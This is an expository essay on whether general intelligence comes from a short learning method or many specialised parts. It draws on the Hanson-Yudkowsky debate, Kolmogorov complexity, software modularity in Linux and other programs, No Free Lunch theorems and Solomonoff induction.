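# Is General Intelligence Simple, or Must It Be Built from Many Parts Like Large Software?

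## What does it mean to say that general intelligence is simple?

General intelligence is the ability to become competent at a very wide range of mental tasks, including tasks unlike any that came before. Humans have it to some degree, since the same brain can learn chess, plumbing, Portuguese and tax law. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have tried since the 1950s to build machines with a similar range, and for most of that time they have disagreed about how complicated such a machine has to be.

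The disagreement is about whether a mind is more like a short learning program or a large piece of software such as the Linux kernel. A programmer can write a working learning program, one that adjusts itself by practice on examples, in a few hundred lines of code, and it can get better at tasks its author never thought about. The Linux kernel, the core of one of the world's most widely used operating systems, has tens of millions of lines, a large share of them for particular disk drives, network cards and graphics chips, and it does only what programmers wrote down.

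The simple-learner view is that a general intelligence learns by a short, general method and gets nearly all its detail from experience. The many-tools view is that broad competence needs many specific parts, and that no short list of general methods is enough. People who argue about these views often apply "simple" to different things, so the views may be less opposed than they look.

### The 2008 debate

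In late 2008 Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), debated the question in a long series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts along with a live rematch from 2011 and a summary by the writer Kaj Sotala. They cared because the answer bears on how suddenly one AI project could pull ahead of all the others. If a few insights account for most of general intelligence, the project that finds the next one might far surpass the rest of the world within weeks, whereas if minds improve by accumulating detail, no single project could gather it faster than everyone else combined.

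Hanson framed the dispute as one between architecture and content. He defined architecture, the overall design of a system, as its "most important, least modular features", and content as its small modular features. A module is a part that does a limited job and interacts with the rest of the system much less than its own pieces interact with each other. The date-handling code in a payroll program is a module because its routines for leap years, month lengths and time zones call one another constantly, while the rest of the program uses it only to get the number of days between two dates. A programmer can replace it in an afternoon. The decision to keep every record in one central database is part of the program's architecture, and replacing that database means changing nearly every part of the program.

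Hanson compared a mind to New York. The city's roads, subways and pipes may all be in the wrong places, but hardly anyone would leave for a city with a better layout, because most of what makes New York worth living in is what fills the layout. Yudkowsky thought a better comparison was a car, a single machine with inputs and outputs.

Yudkowsky asked how much of the AI problem "compresses to large insights" and how much is "unavoidable nitty-gritty". He leaned toward insights, citing the history of science. Alchemists memorised long lists of things one could do with acid, and the work got much easier once chemists understood what was going on underneath. He argued that people who do not understand intelligence mistake their own ignorance for a fact about intelligence. Hanson replied that "some systems can just be a mass of details", such as New York, and that to master such a system one has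 to master the details. Chemistry did turn out to have a compact underlying theory and New York did not, but we can't tell from either example which kind of thing a mind is.

Hanson also asked how many insights would be needed. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would make it about a million times more effective, and he thought even that fell far short of what Yudkowsky's scenario needed. In AI research, he had seen a few architectural ideas recur in systems that had too little content. This counts against a rapid series of discoveries, but much less against the existence of a short method. Yudkowsky had already told him that whether compact insights exist is a separate question from how soon anyone will find them.

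Yudkowsky's favourite evidence was the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. A human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's and mostly the same areas, yet four chimpanzees together cannot match one human, so he concluded that some modest change in design must have made a great difference. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky recalled Hanson replying that this looked like a one-time gain from letting knowledge accumulate through culture. Hanson's *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011) had argued more fully that culture brings little benefit until a species has enough of it, and then brings a lot, so a small improvement near the threshold could have large effects without any great advance in architecture. Both accept that the gap between the species is real, but they disagree about whether human ability comes from the brain's design or from knowledge accumulated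 over thousands of generations.

According to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2016), Hanson doubts that a few more innovations would suffice mainly because he thinks the brain has many modules with differing structures, and that a single mental task may use many of them. The more modules there are, the less the whole gains from an improvement to any one. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering that Sotala borrows for a related question, quantifies this for speed. If a fraction f of a job depends on one part, and that part becomes n times faster, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − f) + f/n) times faster. If a hundred parts share the work equally, f is 0.01, and making one part infinitely fast speeds up the whole by about 1 percent. If one part does nine-tenths of the work, the same improvement speeds up the whole tenfold.

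The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that improving one part leaves the others unchanged. A learning method that builds and repairs the other parts would not count as just one share in a hundred, so the formula would not apply to it.

Yudkowsky and Hanson discussed that possibility in 2011, in the exchange that comes closest to the real disagreement. Yudkowsky offered the human baby as an example of a good architecture that takes in large amounts of raw data and grows into a mind. Hanson agreed about the architecture but added that babies also inherit a lot of content about what to pay attention to, and that adults explicitly teach them. Yudkowsky said he pictured AI developing in much the same way, but with substantially less built in at the start. He also argued that anyone defending the importance of content must show both that minds need a lot of it and that there are no master tricks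 for acquiring it faster. He thought the scientific method had been such a trick. Hanson replied in *Debating Yudkowsky* that science needed enough people in enough contact with each other, and required no change to the brain. That may well be true, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky's logical point, because a mind full of detail could still have acquired nearly all of it by one short method.

### Four things to count

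So the claim that general intelligence is simple could be about the method that learns or the mind that results. It could also be about the training data or the software that surrounds the system after training, because an engineer can keep a learning program short by moving the complications into either one. The table describes all four for a person and for a language model, a program that learns to predict the next piece of a text and can then write, translate, answer questions and produce code.

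| What one counts | In a language model | In a person |
|---|---|---|
| The learner, before it has learned anything | The code for an untrained network and its training rule | What a newborn inherits |
| The data and process of training | A huge body of text, then rounds of practice and correction | Years of seeing, doing, talk and school |
| The learned content | The network's weights after training | An adult's knowledge and skills |
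| The harness, or surrounding software | Tools, memory, instructions and checks | Notebooks, calculators, checklists (a loose parallel) |

OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, shows how much these counts can differ. It is a neural network, which passes numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts the numbers that govern this arithmetic, called weights or parameters. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, which fill 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. The code that defines such a network and its basic training rule fits in a few hundred lines, perhaps thirty kilobytes, if standard mathematical libraries do the multiplying. The weights are therefore roughly ten million times the size of the code, so whether GPT-3 is simple depends on whether the weights are counted.

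In *Foom Update* (2022), Hanson similarly described such systems as having fairly simple architectures and basic algorithms, very large datasets, and enormous numbers of parameters. He allowed that architecture seems to influence their performance substantially, though not obviously more than in earlier AI. Such systems would have many weights on either his view or Yudkowsky's, so the number of weights doesn't require either of them to give up his position.

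### Measuring detail

Lines of code and gigabytes are rough measures, because a wordy programmer can double the lines without adding anything. Mathematicians have a stricter measure called description length, or Kolmogorov complexity (written K), which is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces an object. A string of a million zeros has a tiny description length, since one line of code will print it. So do the first million digits of pi, which look patternless but can be computed by a short program. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have no program much shorter than the list itself.

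Changing the programming language changes K by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a translator between the two languages. K also can't be computed in general. A working program shows that K is no larger than that program's length, but no general method can establish that a shorter program doesn't exist. A short learner that became broadly competent would therefore prove that short learners can do it, while decades of failure to find one would be much weaker evidence that none exists.

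K also makes it possible to trace where the detail in a trained network comes from. Anyone who had the learner, the training data and the random numbers that the training drew on could run the training again and get the same weights. It follows that

K(weights) ≤ K(learner) + K(data) + K(random numbers) + a small overhead.

If the learner is short, as the simple-learner view holds, then almost all the detail in the weights must come from the data, with some contribution from chance.

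The inequality implies that a system that makes its own data can have a short description even if its file of weights is large. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that, as MIRI notes, taught itself the board game Go without studying human games, has a large file of weights, but the rules of Go, a fairly short program and the starting value of a random-number generator would be enough to reproduce it. The file mostly represents computation, and K does not measure how long a program runs. A short program can take impractically long to run, so a proof that one could in principle learn everything does not show that it could do so in a practical amount of time.

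A universal learner can learn every task that some computer program can perform, while a general learner can learn a very wide range of real tasks. Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis, two of the best-known researchers in AI, have publicly disagreed about this distinction. People are general learners but not universal ones. For example, nobody learns to recognise a face from a printed list of the brightness values in a photograph, although the list contains the same information as the photograph. A learner that is universal in principle can be written in a few lines of code. It tries every possible program, shortest first, giving each a little more running time on every pass, until one fits the examples, but this would take far too long for any interesting task. The simple-learner view requires a short learner that is general within a realistic amount of data and time, not a universal one.

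In practice, the two camps differ over how much it takes to write down a learner's inductive bias, which is whatever makes the learner prefer some explanations of its data to others that fit equally well. Suppose the examples are that 1 goes with 2, 2 with 4 and 3 with 6, and the learner has to say what goes with 4. Doubling gives 8. The rule 2x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) also fits all three examples, but gives 14. Nothing in the data favours 8, so a learner that answers 8 must already have had a preference for doubling over the other rule. Every learner that goes beyond its examples has some such bias. "Prefer simple rules" is a short instruction, though it may become longer if it has to define "simple". A list of separate expectations about solid objects, faces, speech and other people's motives would be long.

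### The two views at their strongest

The best argument for the simple-learner view is that people can learn skills that did not exist when the brain evolved. Yudkowsky described the human brain as adapted to a distant world without elaborate scientific arguments or computer programs, yet people now make such arguments and write programs. Evolution cannot have supplied a special part for organic chemistry or debugging, so whatever lets people learn them has to be fairly general. The view requires the learning method to be short compared with what it learns, and an adult's specialised skills to be mostly developed through learning. The method could still be longer than a few hundred lines, hard to discover, or computationally demanding. The brain could also be untidy, and Yudkowsky himself called it haphazard.

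The better defenders of the many-tools view think each tool serves many tasks. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), an interview by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, Hanson said the key to intelligence is having many tools that are not fully general. A memory for places, a sense of how far to trust a stranger and an ability to break a job into steps would each help with hundreds of tasks, and each task would use dozens of such tools. This makes the argument from novelty much weaker, because a new task may need only a new combination of old tools. Hanson expects intelligence to improve through a great many small things because other complex things, including large software, organisms and industries, improve that way. He contrasted this with academics' preference for reducing a subject to a simple essence.

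But the many-tools view conflicts with the simple-learner view only if it covers learning as well as doing. If it meant only that a skilled adult uses many specialised tools, Yudkowsky could agree and add that a short method had built them. He would have to deny the stronger version, in which learning a language, learning to walk and learning whom to trust are different enough to need different equipment from the start, and a system without that equipment would never acquire it, or would take impossibly long to do so.

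The two sides agree on a fair amount, chiefly that a competent adult mind contains a great deal of detail. Hanson expects future superintelligences to owe their breadth mainly to "vast mental content and computational resources", and Yudkowsky's baby needs large amounts of raw data. Both men also accept that a newborn arrives with something built in and that the brain has specialised parts. Yudkowsky thought human abilities come from a variety of systems working together, and he compared hoping for human-like performance in a single field to imagining a world economy that could make only toasters.

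That comparison puts Yudkowsky some way from the purest form of the simple-learner view. He also held that general AI mostly doesn't work until all the parts are present and then improves abruptly, which implies several parts, though few enough for one project to assemble. Others could reasonably propose a modest number of general mechanisms, perhaps one each for prediction, learning from reward, remembering single events and planning, with specialised supports such as an early attraction to faces or sensitivity to speech. Hanson's remark about what babies inherit would fit this view. One could also hold that the learner is short but works only with an elaborate upbringing, or that a short learner provides most of general intelligence and the harness has to supply the rest.

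Nobody has specified how many methods a "short list" may contain. A learner with thirty mechanisms of a thousand lines each would have thirty thousand lines, making it a hundred times as long as the small learning program and about a thousandth as long as the operating system. Yudkowsky could call those mechanisms a handful of insights, while Hanson could object that thirty is many.

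## Why does ordinary software become so complicated, and must a mind be the same?

The main calculation in a payroll program, hours worked times hourly pay, takes one line of code. The rest of the program deals with everything else about paying people. Some people join halfway through a month or work through the night when the clocks change, and each of these cases needs its own code. The program has to send payments in the format the bank accepts and report them on the form the tax office uses. If a hospital, a shipyard and a theatre all buy it, it also needs three sets of overtime rules.

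Programs also grow because later code depends on old decisions. Many programmers of the 1960s and 1970s stored years as two digits to save memory. By the late 1990s so much code relied on those two digits that companies spent years and billions of dollars preparing for the year 2000. Linux developers try never to break an existing program, even if it relies on something that was originally a mistake, so they often keep the old behaviour and add the new behaviour beside it.

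Nobody could work out a bank's file format from a theatre's overtime rules. Facts like these have so little to do with each other that no short program could generate them all, and each one adds to the description length of the whole.

Linux has grown in much this way. Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026) reports 41,605,120 lines on 1 November 2026, of which 31,417,938 are code and the rest are comments and blank lines. According to Leemhuis's *Linux breaks through the 40 million line mark*, the kernel passed 20 million lines in mid-2015, and each new version adds about 400,000 on average. The totals depend somewhat on the counting tool. In *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*, sk ran four tools on the same copy in June 2026 and got totals from 40.4 million to 43.2 million, mainly because one tool skipped about two million lines describing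 hardware layout.

Most of the growth comes from drivers, the code for particular pieces of hardware. The driver for AMD's graphics chips alone has about 6.35 million lines, including long, mostly machine-generated lists of the numbered slots through which the kernel controls the chips. The code that allocates memory and processor time grows very little, though every user needs it.

Programs with a narrower job can stay much smaller. SQLite, a database engine found in most phones, had about 156,000 lines of code in 2023 by its developers' count, and nearly 600 times as many lines of tests. At the other extreme, Google's main code repository, which covered most of the company's products, held about two billion lines in 2015, according to the engineers Rachel Potvin and Josh Levenberg.

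### Why programmers divide programs into modules

Nobody can keep millions of lines of code in mind at once, so programmers divide large programs into modules. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, gave a more general account of why complicated things come in parts. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he called a system nearly decomposable if its parts fall into groups, with strong interactions inside each group and weak ones between groups.

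His example was a building with good insulation between the rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within a room even out in hours, while the rooms take days to match each other. You can therefore predict the next hour in one room without considering the other rooms, and predict the following days using one thermometer per room. Hanson's modules are groups of parts like the cubicles in one room.

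Simon used a story about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, to explain why such systems should be common. Their watches have 1,000 parts each. Customers keep telephoning, and whenever a watchmaker puts down an unfinished assembly to answer, it falls apart. Tempus builds each watch as a single assembly. Hora builds subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch, for a total of 111 assemblies of ten pieces each.

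If the chance of an interruption is p for each piece added, an assembly of n pieces takes an average of ((1 − p)⁻ⁿ − 1)/p steps, including wasted ones. For Tempus, n is 1,000; for Hora, n is 10, and the result must be multiplied by 111.

| Chance of interruption at each step | Tempus's steps per watch | Hora's steps per watch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 2,316,000 | 1,174 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,720 | 1,116 |
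| 1 in 10,000 | 1,052 | 1,111 |

With a one-in-a-hundred chance of an interruption at each step, and a minute for each step, Hora finishes a watch in about twenty hours, while Tempus needs more than four years of continuous work. Simon estimated that Tempus would take about four thousand times as long as Hora, but the exact calculation gives about two thousand. He counted five pieces for each of Hora's attempts, which is the average number lost in an interruption, but about 90% of the attempts succeed and use all ten pieces.

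But when interruptions are rare enough, Tempus is slightly faster, because Hora also has to join the subassemblies. So modules help most when unfinished work is easy to lose. Simon thought this was generally true of evolution, where a complicated form can arise much sooner if there are stable simpler forms on the way to it. He also admitted that the complicated systems we know may tend to come in parts because we fail to notice or understand the ones that don't.

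In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), the software engineer David Parnas asked where the boundaries between modules should go. One of his examples was a small program that makes an index of titles. For each word in a title, the program makes a version of the title that starts with that word, so that "The Architecture of Complexity" also appears under "Complexity". It then sorts all the versions alphabetically.

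The usual design had one module for each step, such as reading the titles, moving the words around and sorting the results. These modules all worked directly on the stored text, so a programmer who changed the storage format had to rewrite them all. Parnas proposed instead giving each decision that might change, such as the storage format, its own module, which other modules could use only through a few fixed requests. A programmer could then change the format by rewriting one module. Parnas called this information hiding. It makes a large program easier to manage but doesn't make it shorter.

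### How modular is Linux?

Alan MacCormack, John Rusnak and Carliss Baldwin quantified the idea in *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* (2006). They compared Linux, which volunteers and companies had developed in the open, with the first public version of Mozilla, a web browser that had begun as a commercial product. For each program, they listed every source file along both sides of a square grid and marked a cell wherever one file called a function in another. They then followed the chains of calls to calculate the "propagation cost", the share of all files that a change to an average file could affect.

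Suppose a program has four files, in which A calls B, B calls C, and D stands alone. A change to C can affect A, B and C, and a change to B can affect A and B. A change to A or D affects only that file. Of the sixteen possible pairs of changed file and affected file, seven can occur, so the propagation cost is 44 percent. If A stops calling B, the propagation cost falls to 31 percent.

The versions of Linux and Mozilla that they compared had roughly 1,700 files each. The propagation cost was about 17 percent for Mozilla and 5 percent for Linux, so a change to an average file could affect nearly 300 files in Mozilla and fewer than 90 in Linux. Later in 1998, Mozilla's developers redesigned it to be more modular, and its propagation cost fell below 3 percent.

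In *Comparing genomes to computer operating systems* (2010), Koon-Kiu Yan and colleagues made a more distant comparison, between the network of function calls in Linux and the network by which genes in the bacterium *Escherichia coli* switch one another on and off. In the bacterium, a few genes at the top control many at the bottom, and the groups of genes that do different jobs are fairly independent. In Linux, many functions at the top call a small set of general-purpose ones, so the groups of functions that do different jobs overlap heavily.

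Yan told Live Science (*Life-Like Computers Would Crash Less, Study Shows*) that an operating system probably uses some of the same routines to send signals to a printer and a monitor, whereas a living thing may use separate sets of proteins to build two components. Sharing saves work, but a mistake in a shared routine can crash everything that uses it. Programmers can find and correct such mistakes, and they have kept adjusting Linux's most heavily used functions. Mutations are random, so a gene that many others depend on can change very little without harm.

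These findings are compatible with Linux's low propagation cost, because the average can be 5 percent even if nearly everything depends on a few routines. The two networks also suggest that how a system came about affects what its modules are like.

### Hanson's argument from software

Hanson uses software as evidence about what a mind must be like. He accepts that computer science has found many short, general tools. Sorting methods can order any list far faster than a person could, and linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, makes useful predictions in many fields. But programmers solve most real problems by combining such tools in complicated ways, and their main difficulty is usually keeping those combinations under control. Hanson argues that architecture matters much less in such systems than the mass of detail. A mind able to do people's jobs would have to cover a range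 about as broad as the world economy, so he expects it to be very complicated too. He doubts that any one new tool, including the method behind AlphaGo Zero, would change this.

Hanson's *AI As Software Grant* proposed a research project that would assume human-level AI will come mainly from the continued accumulation of software packages, with costs and values distributed much as they have been so far. He also challenged anyone who expected future software to be different to say how, in terms a software engineer or economist would understand.

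Hanson makes a related argument about value. He told AI Impacts that in industry, education and academic work, most of the total value of people's tools comes from the more specific ones, and only a little from the most general. He sees no reason for intelligence to be an exception. He said that a mind might be simple if it had ten pieces, but not if it had a hundred thousand. He suspects that people expect a few big pieces because they picture intelligence as whatever made the mathematician John von Neumann so much better than everyone else, and find it hard to believe that he was better at a hundred thousand small things. That may explain why some people hold the simple-learner view, but it isn't evidence against that view.

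Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI research, had reached a similar view by thinking about everyday abilities such as a child's play with blocks. In *The Society of Mind* (1986) he described the mind as a very large number of small "agents", none of them intelligent on its own. An agent for building a tower calls on others that choose a place to start, add a block and decide when to stop. The one that adds blocks calls on agents for finding, grasping and moving. Minsky credited human intelligence to the diversity of these parts, writing, "The trick is that there is no trick." The book is mostly a set of proposals, and it doesn't establish how much of this equipment a child inherits, since an agent for stacking blocks, for example, could be learned.

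### Does the argument apply to a mind?

Hanson is right that short, general tools exist and that useful programs combine many of them. But people write software, with growing help from AI models, whereas a mind learns. When a new graphics chip comes out, somebody has to find out how it works and write a Linux driver for it. In a system that learns, nobody has to write most of the detail, which seems a fair answer to Hanson's challenge.

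The people who wrote Linux had to learn the details they put into it, such as how graphics chips work. According to sk, more than 2,000 developers contributed to version 7.1, over 300 of them for the first time. Even if all their brains learned by one short method, Linux would still have more than forty million lines, so its size isn't evidence against the view that the learner is simple.

Both sides accept that a broadly competent system contains a great deal of detail. To use software as evidence against a short learner, Hanson must also assume that no short method could acquire all that detail in a practical amount of time. We can't test that assumption by looking at programs that don't learn.

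The comparison with the world economy has a similar weakness. Billions of people divide the economy's jobs among them, and most know how to do only a few. A surgeon and a programmer differ mainly in their training. Hanson asked about the whole range of jobs because he was considering whether one AI system could outdo everyone else combined. Such a system would need an enormous amount of learned content, but it too might acquire all of it through training.

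One critic of Hanson, in the discussion below *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, goes further and argues that very powerful planners will have designs of low complexity, because engineering things in the physical world isn't a hard problem in complexity theory. But complexity theory is mostly about how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with its size, while the dispute with Hanson is about how long the program has to be. Payroll is computationally easy, but it still takes a long program full of particular facts.

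Hanson's claim that detail matters more than architecture is true of what a program can do today. Mozilla's redesign changed its architecture a great deal, but it remained a web browser, and most of what it could do came from thousands of details about how to display pages. Architecture has more effect on how easily people can add the next detail. MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin studied several versions of a commercial product in *The Impact of Component Modularity on Design Evolution* and found that tightly connected parts were harder to remove and maintain than loosely connected ones. If the same is true of minds, a better architecture could matter a lot by making learning faster, even in a mind that consists almost entirely of detail.

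The claim about value is harder to test, because tools that work together don't have separate values. A graphics driver is useless without the part of the kernel that manages memory, and a computer that can't display anything isn't much use to most people. Reading is one of hundreds of things children learn at school, but they need it for nearly all the others.

Pang and Maslov (2013) measured how widely different components are used, comparing the genes of about 500 species of bacteria with the software packages on more than two million Linux computers. In both, many components are rare and progressively fewer are more common, except for a cluster that appears in nearly every system. This fits Hanson's picture of a few general tools and a great many specific ones. It doesn't show that most of the value is in the specific ones, since the components in the cluster may be essential.

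### Would any mind have modules?

Another objection is that software has modules because of programmers' limits, and a mind that nobody had to write or understand might not need them. Parnas recommended information hiding partly so that people could work on one module without knowing the details of the rest. In *Exploring the Duality between Product and Organizational Architectures*, MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin tested whether a product's structure tends to mirror that of the organisation that made it. They paired programs written by loosely connected groups, such as open-source volunteers, with similar programs written by single companies. In every pair, the loosely connected group's program was more modular, by as much as a factor of eight. Mozilla also became several times more modular within a year while remaining a web browser, so the task alone can't have determined how modular it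 was.

But any process that builds something complicated has limits, just as programmers do. It has to find a design that works without trying every possibility, and it does better if it can repair one part without damaging the others and reuse parts that already work. Simon illustrated the search problem with a safe that has ten dials, each with a hundred settings. A burglar who can only test complete combinations will need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at the right setting, the burglar can solve them one at a time, in about five hundred attempts on average. The clicks help so much because each dial's correct setting doesn't depend on the others, and modules are useful because of the same independence.

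Evolution faces these problems too and has also produced modules, so they are more than a convenience for people with limited memories. *The regulatory network of E. coli metabolism as a Boolean dynamical system* (2008) found that the upper and middle layers of the network controlling the bacterium's metabolism form small groups that behave independently. Most interaction between groups occurs among the genes for enzymes in the bottom layer. If the network is disturbed while its surroundings stay the same, it soon returns to its previous state, but it can still respond flexibly when the surroundings change.

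The pressure towards modules may be weaker in a neural network. Gradient descent, the usual training method, calculates for every weight at once which direction of change would reduce the network's errors. This is a little like hearing a faint click from every dial at once, although the right setting for one weight does depend on the others. Training also rarely loses earlier progress the way Tempus did. Networks might still develop modules for other reasons, and researchers have run experiments to see when they do.

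Even if every mind has modules, its description need not be long. Simon observed that systems with many parts often have only a few kinds of part. Proteins, for example, are built from twenty amino acids. He also showed that a square of 64 letters can be written in 35 symbols when the same small blocks recur in it. A thousand copies of one module can be described almost as briefly as a single copy and a rule for arranging them. Drivers for a thousand different devices need a far longer description, because each contains facts the others lack. The many-tools view therefore requires a mind's modules to differ from one another before learning begins.

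A mind's modules don't have to match the tasks people do. A carpenter's toolbox contains a saw, a drill and a tape measure, but no separate device for making wardrobes or bookcases. Each tool does one limited operation, and a job uses several of them. Thirty tools, taken five at a time, give 142,506 different sets, even ignoring the order in which they are used. So a modular mind could learn chemistry without inheriting a chemistry module.

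But a modular mind would also need something to choose which part to use next, as a carpenter chooses tools. Minsky thought developing such managers was a large part of growing up, and he named the idea after his colleague Seymour Papert. Young children often say that a tall, thin glass holds more water than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same water from one to the other. In Minsky's account, they can already compare heights and widths but have not yet developed a manager to handle conflicts between the two comparisons.

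If a short, general method can learn to choose among the tools for almost any task, much of what makes a mind general is in that method, and the tools mostly support it. But if each kind of task needs its own inherited rules for choosing, the many-tools view applies to the choosing as well. We can't learn which is right from ordinary software, because programmers do most of the choosing before the program runs.

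## How much can a short learning program learn?

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed building an intelligent machine by writing a small part of it and teaching it the rest. He wanted a computer that could succeed in the imitation game, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He wrote that he would be surprised if succeeding took more than a billion binary digits of storage, about half his figure for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so a billion would have taken him a million days. Sixty people could do the work in fifty years if they discarded none of it.

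Turing suggested writing a program to imitate a child's mind instead, and then educating it. He supposed that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and he expected teaching it to take about as much work as teaching a human child. He didn't estimate how long the child program would be. If ten kilobytes (80,000 binary digits) were enough, he could have written it in eighty days, compared with about three thousand years of one person's work for the adult program.

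The work of finding the right child machine would offset some of that saving. Turing expected to try one after another, a process he compared to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose a change to fix it, whereas mutations are random. He was undecided about whether to make the child machine as simple as possible or to build in a complete system of logic, in which case definitions and propositions would fill most of its memory. His hope that the notebook starts out nearly blank favours the simple-learner view, but the idea of teaching machines doesn't, because either kind of machine could be taught.

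### Where a trained network's detail comes from

The description length of a neural network's trained weights can't exceed that of the code, the data and the random numbers put together, apart from a small overhead. Short code can supply only a little of the detail in the weights, so the rest must come from the data or the random numbers. The random numbers usually come from a generator that needs only a short starting value, called a seed.

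Suppose the code takes up ten kilobytes, or 80,000 bits, and the network has a trillion weights of 16 bits each. (The training code of leading AI companies is much longer than that.) The weights take up 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, or two terabytes, which is 200 million times as much storage as the code. They take up the same space before training, when they are random-looking numbers that anyone could reproduce from the code and a 64-bit seed. The description length of the untrained network is therefore at most about 80,064 bits. Training doesn't change the size of the file, but it can greatly increase the description length by adding detail from the data.

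A long description may contain nothing useful. If engineers set the initial weights by tossing coins, the untrained network would take about 1.6 × 10¹³ bits to describe and still be unable to do anything.

Turing made a similar calculation for his child machine. He pointed out that if a teacher can communicate with a pupil only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information the pupil receives can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments. His example was a child learning the poem "Casabianca" by heart. Identifying one letter takes nearly five yes-or-no answers, so a thousand letters would take almost five thousand. If every "no" came as a blow, the child would receive more than two thousand blows. Turing therefore wanted other channels, such as a language in which the teacher could give orders. Training compares a language model's prediction with the actual text at every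 word, so the model gets most of its information through a much wider channel than reward.

The limit on the weights' description length applies to bad learners as well as good ones. A program that only copied its training data into the weights would stay within the limit but be useless on any case not in the data. To handle new cases, a learner also needs an inductive bias.

### Why every learner needs a bias

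The No Free Lunch theorems prove that no learner does better than chance when its results are averaged over all possible problems. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the example of a rule that turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a whole number in the same range. A learner sees that the rule leaves 4, 8 and 11 unchanged, and has to predict what it does to 0.

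The three observations eliminate a huge number of rules but don't make any answer more likely than another, even though most people would answer 0. The rule could turn each of the sixteen numbers the learner hasn't seen into any of nineteen values, so 19¹⁶ rules, or about 288 quintillion, fit the observations. Of these, 19¹⁵ turn 0 into 0, and the same number turn it into each of the other eighteen values.

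Statistical learning theory explains why it helps to prefer a small family of rules, but not which small family to choose. If a family has few members, it is less likely that one of them fits the observations by luck. Suppose every rule keeps only the remainder after dividing by 19. The rule "leave the number as it is" then belongs to the family of straight-line rules ax + b, which has 361 members. The rule x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) also fits the observations, but it turns 0 into 9. It belongs to a family of the same size, the rules of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. This second family looks contrived to people because they already prefer the first.

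Experience with earlier problems doesn't remove the difficulty, because choosing a bias from past problems is itself a learning problem, and the same counting applies to it. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model of evolution. In an infinite population, each creature is born with one fixed rule and survives each day only if its rule leaves that day's number unchanged. The numbers on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11, so the remaining creatures all have rules that leave those three unchanged. If every rule was equally common at the start, only one in nineteen of these creatures will survive a new number on the fourth day. Selection can produce good learners only if the original population was already biased. In real evolution it probably was, since simple mechanisms form by chance more often than complicated ones.

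*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) argues that the No Free Lunch theorems do not rule out a general-purpose learner, although people often cite them as proof that one is impossible. Its objection is that the theorems count every possible problem equally. On that assumption, the paper points out, a thousand years of blue skies would give no reason to expect a blue sky tomorrow rather than a green one.

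Nearly all the problems in such an average have no pattern. In the example with 19 numbers, a complete table for one rule takes about 81 bits. There are fewer than 2⁴⁰ programs shorter than 40 bits, so fewer than one rule in a trillion can have a description that short. An average over all rules is therefore almost entirely an average over random tables, which no person could learn either.

Lattimore and Hutter prove that if simpler problems are more likely, some learner beats chance. They call their first result "extremely weak", since the learner sees all but a few cases and does only slightly better than a coin toss on the rest. They get better results for highly structured problems, provided the training examples are good.

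So the simple-learner view and the many-tools view both require an inductive bias, and No Free Lunch doesn't determine how long the description of that bias must be. Ray Solomonoff showed in 1964 that this description can be very short.

### Solomonoff's universal predictor

Solomonoff induction predicts the next symbol in a string of 0s and 1s. It treats every possible program as a possible explanation of the string. A program that is L bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the weight. It discards any program whose output disagrees with the symbols so far, then combines the remaining programs' predictions of the next symbol according to their weights.

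Suppose the string so far is 0101010101, the shortest program that continues the alternation is 20 bits long, and the shortest program that prints this string followed by a 1 is 30 bits long. The first program gets 2¹⁰ times as much weight as the second, so if we ignore all other programs, the method gives 0 a probability of about 99.9 percent. An equivalent definition fits in one sentence: the probability of a string is the chance that a computer's output will begin with it if coin tosses determine each bit of the program.

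This short definition comes with a strong guarantee. Legg, Poland and Zeugmann (2008) explain in *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* that if the true process is one of the hypotheses, the learner's total error over an unlimited future is no larger than the description length of that process. The total error is therefore at most about the number of bits a teacher would need to state the answer.

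Letting all the programs vote greatly lowers the limit on the learner's total error. If the true process has a 20-bit description, the limit is about 14 by the measure Legg and colleagues use. For a learner that follows only the program with the greatest weight, the limit is about 22 million, although the actual error is often much smaller.

Solomonoff induction can also be compared with a rival predictor without assuming anything about where the data come from. Ebtekar and colleagues score both by log loss. A predictor loses one bit if it gave probability 1/2 to the symbol that came next, two bits if it gave 1/4, and nothing if it gave 1.

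A rival program of L bits is included in the vote with a weight of about 2⁻ᴸ. The vote therefore gives the whole string at least about 2⁻ᴸ times the probability that the rival gives it. This means the vote's total log loss is at most about L bits more than the rival's, however long the string is. For any rival that fits in ten kilobytes, the difference over a trillion symbols is at most about 80,000 bits, or less than a ten-millionth of a bit per symbol.

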